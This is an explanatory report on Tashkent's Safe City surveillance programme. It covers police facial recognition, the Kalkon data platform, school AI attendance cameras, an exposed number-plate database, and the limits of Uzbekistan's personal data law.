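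Two presidential acts underlie the recent expansion. According to the president's office, a 2023 act set the mechanisms for the national rollout, but the office gives neither its number nor its terms. Officials cite the second act, Resolution PR-1 of 5 January 2026, as the basis for the new camera work in Tashkent's Mirabad district. Its title, as given in gov.uz's *A critical discussion was held at the Tashkent City Department of Justice* (2026), refers to creating "a Safe Environment in Mahallas". The official summaries of the two acts do not explain who may search the images or how long the police may keep them.

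The police use the network through Kalkon. When Kalkon started in Tashkent, the control centre's map combined 55 databases from bodies including the health, justice and transport ministries, the National Guard and the tax committee. The centre also had access to the land register and to systems whose names translate as "E-address" and "E-guest". Officers could therefore use a face or a place to find a person's records without asking another agency. By January 2026, Kalkon was running in every regional police department.

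### From a camera image to a police alert

Sultanov described the matching only briefly, as a comparison between a chosen image and the biometric database. Live face identification generally works like this:

1. A camera sends video to a data centre or control room.
2. Software finds each face in the picture and converts it into a set of numbers, called a template.
3. The software compares the template with those of people on a watch list and gives each pair a similarity score.
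4. If a score passes a set threshold, the system sends an alert with both pictures, the place and the time.
5. An officer compares the pictures and decides whether the match looks right.
6. The control room sends a patrol, which stops the person and checks their identity.

With a low threshold, the system misses fewer wanted people but stops more innocent ones. According to Yau, an official in Dushanbe, the capital of neighbouring Tajikistan, told Radio Ozodi that cameras would send an alert for anyone who looked "25 percent like a wanted person". That sounds very low, although scores from different systems are not comparable. The official accounts of Safe City give neither a threshold nor an error rate.

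Even a small error rate produces many false alerts when the cameras scan a whole city. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they scan a million faces a day and wrongly match one innocent person in every 100,000. That makes ten false alerts a day. If the system also correctly identifies four wanted people, only four of the 14 alerts are right. If the cameras scan two million faces and the same four wanted people pass by, there are 20 false alerts, and only one alert in six is right.

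A careful officer in step 5 could quickly compare 14 pairs of photographs and reject most of the false matches before a patrol stops anyone. But in 2022 the president's office presented the minimal role of "the human factor" in the Situational Analytical Center's work as an advantage. Law No. 1115 bans relying solely on AI for legally significant decisions, but it is unclear whether stopping someone in the street counts as one.

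### Graded mahallas, smart districts and patrol robots

The police are concentrating new cameras where they expect the most crime. Uzbekistan's Ministry of Internal Affairs classes four of Mirabad district's 39 mahallas as high-risk, nine as medium-risk and 26 as stable (*Implementation of targeted measures to enhance public safety in Mirabad district*, 2026). This appears to be a red, yellow and green scale, since officials in Andijan call the worst mahallas "red". One Mirabad mahalla, Kuylyk-ota, is getting facial-recognition cameras, emergency buttons and more patrols.

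It makes sense to put cameras where crime is high, but more cameras and patrols will also detect more offences. If the police count those offences in the next grading, a mahalla may stay in the high-risk group even if it has become safer. Residents of high-risk mahallas also pass facial-recognition cameras far more often than other residents, regardless of their own conduct.

In February 2026, specialists from the ministry's Safe City centre checked the cameras already installed in Mirabad. They found that the equipment fully met the technical standards, and officials want the district to be a model for the country, according to gov.uz's *A video surveillance system with intelligent technology is being implemented* (2026). The centre develops the network, so it was inspecting its own programme, and the account does not mention any test of how accurately the cameras recognise people.

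In Chilanzar district, specialists went through mahallas, shops and side streets that month to choose sites for new cameras. *Step-by-Step Implementation of the “Safe City” Concept in Chilanzar district* (Uzbekistan's Ministry of Internal Affairs, 2026) says each site needs a power supply and a stable internet connection, and the video will go to one central platform. Chilanzar had the most cases of domestic violence, robbery and hooliganism of the country's 208 districts, according to *President of Uzbekistan chaired a videoconference meeting on creating a safe environment* (Dunyo, 2026). Street cameras may help with robbery and hooliganism but can do little about domestic violence.

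By April, Chilanzar also had an AI platform for its local administration. The President of Uzbekistan's *Digital governance and new security model introduced in Mirzo-Ulugbek district* (2026) describes a similar platform in Mirzo-Ulugbek district, called "Smart District", which connects about 30 organisations that used to work separately, from utilities to banks, and tracks residents' complaints. Its "Safe District" component monitors offences, while others forecast tax revenue and track school absences. Mirziyoyev ordered the capital's other districts to adopt the system. Each district office will then handle burst pipes, unpaid taxes and crime on one platform, which is convenient for officials but gives more of them a reason to look at policing data.

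The National Guard, a separate force from the police, is testing drones and ground robots for Tashkent's parks and wants them in service by the end of 2026. According to UZ24's *Toshkent bog‘larida jamoat tartibini robotlar nazorat qilishi mumkin* (2026), the robots can detect crowds forming, look for signs of an offence and send recordings to a control centre, where officers make the decisions. The Guard had earlier tested drones with facial recognition in the Magic City park.

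It has also invited bids for two patrol robots called ROBOPATRUL, at a starting price of 450 million soums (about $37,000) for the pair. The robots must follow a route, avoid obstacles and return to base when the battery runs low. Bidding closed on 13 November, which leaves the winner about seven weeks to deliver them in time for the launch this year. The plan is to connect them to Safe City later.

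### What the crime figures show

According to official figures, crimes in the Tashkent metro fell by 46.5% in 2019, from 1,253 to 670, and police detained 12 wanted people. The fall does not show that facial recognition works, because the technology was only on trial at some stations that year, and the metro was also installing ordinary modern cameras and building a central video room.

Recorded crime in the city had already fallen just as sharply before the metro trial. Tashkent Times reported 3,020 offences in the first months of 2018, down 47% from 5,700 a year earlier. Either crime was falling quickly for other reasons or the police were recording less of it.

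Kalkon's results are also hard to judge. In December 2023 the president's office reported that the Tashkent centre had helped solve 925 crimes soon after they happened, but it did not say over what period or how many of them police would have solved anyway. It also reported that officers reached the scene in three to five minutes. Yet in January 2026 Mirziyoyev announced a new system to get patrols in Chilanzar to the scene within five minutes. If the earlier figure was right for the whole city, Chilanzar should already have met that target. He also ordered round-the-clock patrols there in three shifts, which the government had already announced for the capital in 2018.

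Results from Kenya give reason for caution about claims that Safe City systems reduce crime. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46% in 2015 in the areas its system covered. CSIS compared this claim with police statistics, which showed a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the cameras were installed.

On the day his office praised Safe City for saving "several hundred billion soums", Mirziyoyev criticised the deputy interior minister responsible for information technology over a lack of tangible results and reprimanded the head of the Tashkent police. He also said that 186 billion soums, roughly $15 million, had been embezzled in the ministry's procurement, according to Dunyo. It is not clear whether any of that money was meant for cameras.

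Mirabad, the intended model for the country, had a rate of 182.3 crimes that officials consider preventable per 100,000 residents in late October 2026, against a city average of 131.5, according to Nuz.uz. Senators asked for an analysis of the causes in every mahalla. The higher rate does not prove that the cameras failed, since the district was already a problem area when the programme began and cameras can bring more offences to light. Judging their effect would require the district's rate before the work started and figures from similar mahallas without the new cameras.

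## School cameras, the exposed number-plate database and the privacy objections

In many countries, a data protection law limits who may search police camera images and how long the police may keep them. Uzbekistan has had a data protection law since 2019, but it exempts most police work. It gives more protection to the pupils whom Tashkent's schools now record with facial-recognition cameras, and perhaps to the drivers whose number plates were on a police server that a researcher found open on the internet in 2025.

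### What the personal data law requires

Uzbekistan's president signed the law "On Personal Data" on 2 July 2019, and it took effect that October. It defines biometric data as personal data about the features of a person's body. Under Article 26, an organisation may use such data to identify people only with their consent.

The exceptions are international treaties, the administration of justice, enforcement proceedings and, in an unofficial translation of the Republic of Uzbekistan's law (2019), "other cases provided by law". The Russian text uses the term "legislation", which in Uzbekistan normally includes presidential decrees and Cabinet resolutions. The government can therefore probably create exceptions without asking parliament.

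For adults, consent can take any form that leaves proof. It must be in writing only for "special" data, such as health, religion or political views, and faces are not on that list. A parent or guardian must consent for a child in writing, on paper or electronically. If people withdraw their consent, the organisation must destroy their data. It must also tell people in writing when it adds them to a database, unless it is a state body exercising its powers. A district administration that runs school cameras could try to use that exemption.

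None of this binds the police when they are fighting crime, because Article 3 excludes from the law any data obtained through intelligence work, "combating crime, law enforcement" and similar activities. People on a police watch list therefore have no right under this law to see their data or have it deleted. In March 2026 parliament widened the exclusions to cover information on defence and national security, as Vakhidov & Partners explain. It is less clear whether the police exemption covers footage of passers-by who are not suspects, though the police could argue that they have to film everyone to find the few they want.

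The same exemption limits what a person can do about a wrong match. Article 24 bans fully automated decisions with legal consequences unless the person has agreed in writing or a contract or legislation allows them. Even then, the operator must explain the procedure, hear any objection and answer in writing within ten days. Someone the police stop because of a false match probably cannot use this article and would have to complain under other laws.

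The AI legislation of 2026 offers little more help. The police exemption may not apply to Law No. 1115's ban on relying solely on AI, because the ban is in a separate law, but the summary on Gov.uz mentions no complaints procedure. The AI ethics rules give users a right to an explanation of a system's algorithms, but "users" seems to mean the people who operate the system, not the people it films.

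Two government bodies supervise compliance, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Data Protection in Uzbekistan*. The Personalization Agency, part of the Ministry of Justice since 2023, keeps a register of databases and can issue binding orders. The State Inspection on Informatization and Telecommunication monitors the owners of databases. Official state information systems do not have to be in the register. An official who processes data unlawfully faces a fine of about $1,450, and a repeat offence can lead to prosecution.

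### Face recognition in the classroom

The Ministry of Internal Affairs announced plans for Face ID in schools in May 2021, according to Kun.uz's *Schools to introduce Face ID system to monitor students* (2021). The ministry also wanted classroom cameras that record sound, partly to improve the schools' cooperation with the police.

Four years later the city administration took up the idea. On 29 August 2025 the mayor, Shavkat Umurzakov, ordered cameras for 10th- and 11th-grade classrooms in all of Tashkent's secondary schools, starting with 250 classrooms at 31 schools in Almazar district. The "Smart School" software was to take attendance, monitor the quality of teaching and use AI to analyse pupils' mental state, according to Qalampir.uz's *Cameras to monitor senior students' attendance in Tashkent schools*. The website xalqtaliminfo.uz reports that a deputy mayor, Durdona Rakhimova, proposed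 the plan.

Analysing pupils' mental state raises a separate legal problem, because data on mental health are "special" data, which the law bans organisations from processing without written consent, with some exceptions. It is also doubtful whether the software could judge mental state, since a camera can detect a frown or closed eyes but not whether the pupil is unhappy, tired or just thinking.

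By spring 2026 several schools in the city were testing facial-recognition cameras. The Ministry of Preschool and School Education confirmed the trial after a discussion on social media. Asia-Plus's *Facial recognition cameras are being tested in Tashkent schools* gives the official position, drawing on reports by Kun.uz and Fergana. Class teachers already record attendance on a platform called e-maktab, and the cameras would be an additional check. Parents would be able to watch the video live, which may reassure them but would also show them other people's children. If a child repeatedly missed school without a good reason, the authorities could hold the parents liable under Article 47 of the code of administrative offences.

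The city has since concentrated on Sergeli district. When Mirziyoyev visited its administration on 4 July 2026, officials showed him a situation centre that combines 17 information systems. They also presented "AI Davomat" ("AI Attendance"), which identifies unexcused absences. Mirziyoyev repeated his order to extend such systems to the capital's other districts, according to *President briefed on digitalization efforts in Sergeli district* (President of Uzbekistan, 2026).

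Tashkent City Administration's *Digitalization in Sergeli schools* describes two further plans that the city presented that summer at a seminar for school directors. Smart cameras will register pupils as they enter and leave school, and parents will receive a notification. A "Unified Social Monitoring Information System" will hold data on pupils who need social protection and on those "under internal control", whose status officials will monitor continuously. The city does not define "internal control", but the term probably refers to pupils whom schools watch because of their behaviour. A single database could help social workers who deal with both groups, but it could also lead officials to treat children from poor families as potential troublemakers.

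By mid-August, 177 of the 345 classrooms for grades 9 to 11 in Sergeli had cameras, and the city wanted to equip the rest by 25 August, according to UzA's *Poytaxtda “Aqlli maktab” tizimi joriy etilmoqda* (2026). The cameras send their data to the district's situation centre. Besides taking attendance, they are meant to detect strangers and analyse how active pupils are in lessons.

The system was running by 18 September. It covers 26 schools and texts parents if a child misses lessons without a valid reason (Matnazarov, 2026, *Sergelidagi 26 ta maktabda SI Davomat tizimi ishga tushdi*). It also analyses pupils' activity and teaching methods by subject, class and teacher. The city will use the results to support teachers and refine their performance targets, according to UzA's *Toshkentda o‘quvchilar davomatini nazorat qilishga qaratilgan yangi tizim ishga tushirildi* (2026), so the attendance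 system is also a way to assess teachers. The city calls Sergeli a pilot but already plans to extend the system to Tashkent's other schools in stages. UzA gives no date for this and mentions no test that the pilot must pass first.

In November 2026 the education minister, Erkinjon Turdimov, said that fewer than half of pupils came to lessons in some schools in Uzbekistan, Nuz.uz reported. Staff can notice absence on that scale without facial recognition. The cameras may be more useful for catching pupils who arrive in the morning and then skip certain lessons, or teachers who mark absent pupils as present.

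Taking attendance with a classroom camera is face identification, but it is easier than finding a wanted person in a city because the software can compare each face with a short list. The more likely mistake is to miss a pupil who is there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 345 classrooms hold 25 pupils each and the software misses 1% of them. It would wrongly mark about 86 pupils absent every day. A teacher's register could correct this, but it is unclear from the official accounts which record counts when the two disagree, which matters to parents who could face a penalty.

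### The open number-plate database

On 23 December 2025 the American technology news site TechCrunch reported that anyone on the internet could access a police database of vehicle images without a password. Anurag Sen, the security researcher who found it, said that it gave access to millions of photos and videos, detailed vehicle movements and the exact locations of cameras, according to Kun.uz's *Interior Ministry responds to reports on alleged vulnerabilities in road camera platform* (2025). TechCrunch reported that the data could be used to trace one driver for six months. Maxvision, a company from Shenzhen, China, developed the system, and the Ministry of Internal Affairs' Department of Public Security operated it.

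The number-plate system had about a hundred banks of cameras across the country, including some in Tashkent. UzDaily's *Uzbekistan’s National Vehicle Tracking System Exposed Online* reports that they were used to spot drivers who ran red lights or did not wear seat belts, among other things. Red Hot Cyber's *Uzbekistan License Plate Surveillance System Exposed Online* (2025) dates the database to September 2024.

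Lieutenant Colonel Sukhrob Tursunov of the Road Safety Service, the traffic police, responded at a press briefing the next day. He said the researchers had found a "sandbox", a server for testing newly connected cameras with "simulated materials". According to Tashkent Times, he said that tests usually last ten days and that the server held only photographs of vehicles, with no personal data. He also said that Uzbekistan has more than 5,000 traffic cameras, so the researchers, who counted about a hundred, had not seen the whole system.

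The ministry's statement dealt mostly with a different site, where drivers can view the evidence for their fines. They scan a QR code on the fine notice to open it, without a password, but Tursunov said nobody could find other people's links by trial and error. The ministry added that all its systems had passed a three-stage security check.

Parts of this defence are hard to reconcile. Tursunov said that an investigation had not confirmed any vulnerability, but he also said that the test server and associated systems were now secure, which suggests that they had not been before. Ten-day tests do not easily explain a database that was more than a year old and held millions of files. Tursunov also denied that the traffic cameras track vehicles, yet he mentioned a separate server, on a closed network, that records vehicle movements. His point about scale is stronger, because even with several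 cameras each, a hundred banks would be a small part of the national network.

Accounts also differ on who failed to reply to whom. TechCrunch reported that the ministry had not responded. The ministry said it had received no letters about the problem, but confirmed that the state Cybersecurity Center had received an inquiry from the journalist Zack Whittaker on 17 December, according to UzDaily's *Uzbek Ministry of Internal Affairs Denies Reports of Data Leak*. Tursunov said the centre had tried to contact Whittaker and had heard nothing back.

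The traffic police also argued that a number plate is not personal data, but the law's definition includes information "giving the possibility of his identification". The police can look up a car's owner from its plate, and a neighbour or colleague may already know whose car it is.

Seat-belt checks weaken the argument further, because a picture that shows a missing belt will usually show the driver too. Some of these cameras belong to private businesses, which register them and pass the data to the traffic police. Since October 2026 the rules have also let privately owned cameras record drivers without seat belts, with their faces visible. Each recorded violation includes three photographs, a 6-to-10-second video, the time, the vehicle's speed and the GPS coordinates. The police exemption may cover these images once the police have them. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover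 a copy that the camera's owner kept, or whether owners may keep copies at all.

The traffic police use 14 different camera systems, some of them Russian or Belarusian. This makes them less dependent on one supplier than the buyers of Huawei's "Safe Cities" that CSIS warned about, but it also gives them more systems to keep secure.

### Who objects, and on what evidence

Journalists and legal scholars have been the main critics of Tashkent's camera systems. International rights groups have often criticised Uzbekistan but seem to have published little about the cameras. Human Rights Watch's 2019 warning about facial recognition concerned Bishkek, the capital of neighbouring Kyrgyzstan, and Freedom House's score of 29 out of 100 for Uzbekistan measures internet freedom.

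Asia-Plus argued that schools need explicit consent to process children's faces and pointed out that officials had not said whether parents had given it. By law, the organisation must prove it obtained consent. The city could argue that school attendance is one of the "other cases provided by law", but it would then have to name the legislation that allows it. Asking parents would be simpler. Because teachers already take attendance on e-maktab, a school could leave a child out of the face database and still know whether the child was there.

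In October 2025, deputies approved a bill that would require a parent's consent to film children under 16, and clear warning signs for cameras in public places, according to Kun.uz's *Deputies approve amendments to ban filming citizens without their consent* (2025). The bill had apparently not taken effect by the following spring, since Asia-Plus wrote that there was still no duty to tell people about filming. Its age limit would exclude many pupils in Sergeli, because those in the upper grades are often 16 or older. The 2019 law's rule on parental consent covers all minors.

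Raimov and Abdumo‘minova (2026), two scholars at the National University of Uzbekistan, criticise the lack of independent oversight in the country's personal data law. Their paper, *O‘zbekiston Respublikasining “Shaxsga doir ma’lumotlar to‘g‘risida”gi Qonunining huquqiy tahlili*, compares the law with the European Union's data protection regulation. They argue that the Personalization Agency has a potential conflict of interest when a state body mishandles data, because the agency is part of the executive. They propose an independent commission that answers to parliament. Their criticism concerns the law in general, but it would apply to a parent who complained about the city's school cameras. Their claim that the law gives people no right to object to automated decisions is less convincing because it overlooks Article 24.

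They also object that an organisation that leaks personal data does not have to tell the regulator or the people affected, and they want this required within 72 hours. The public learned of the open number-plate server from TechCrunch. A 72-hour rule might not have changed this, because police data are exempt from the law. The new duty would have to name the police explicitly to cover them. The rule would make more difference in schools, where parents could at least ask for their child's data to be deleted after a leak.

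The fear that the cameras could be turned on critics of the state is based on the state's record rather than on any documented case involving the cameras. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026*, eight Muslim men who had met to discuss Islam received prison terms from a court in the southern city of Karshi in December 2024. The shortest was six years and the longest ten and a half. In February 2025 Mirziyoyev signed a law that punishes parents who let their children receive "illegal" religious education with a fine of about $275 or up to 15 days in jail. To prosecute such cases, investigators need to know who went where and whom they met. Face identification and records of vehicle movements can provide this information, and the personal data law would not stop the police from using them.
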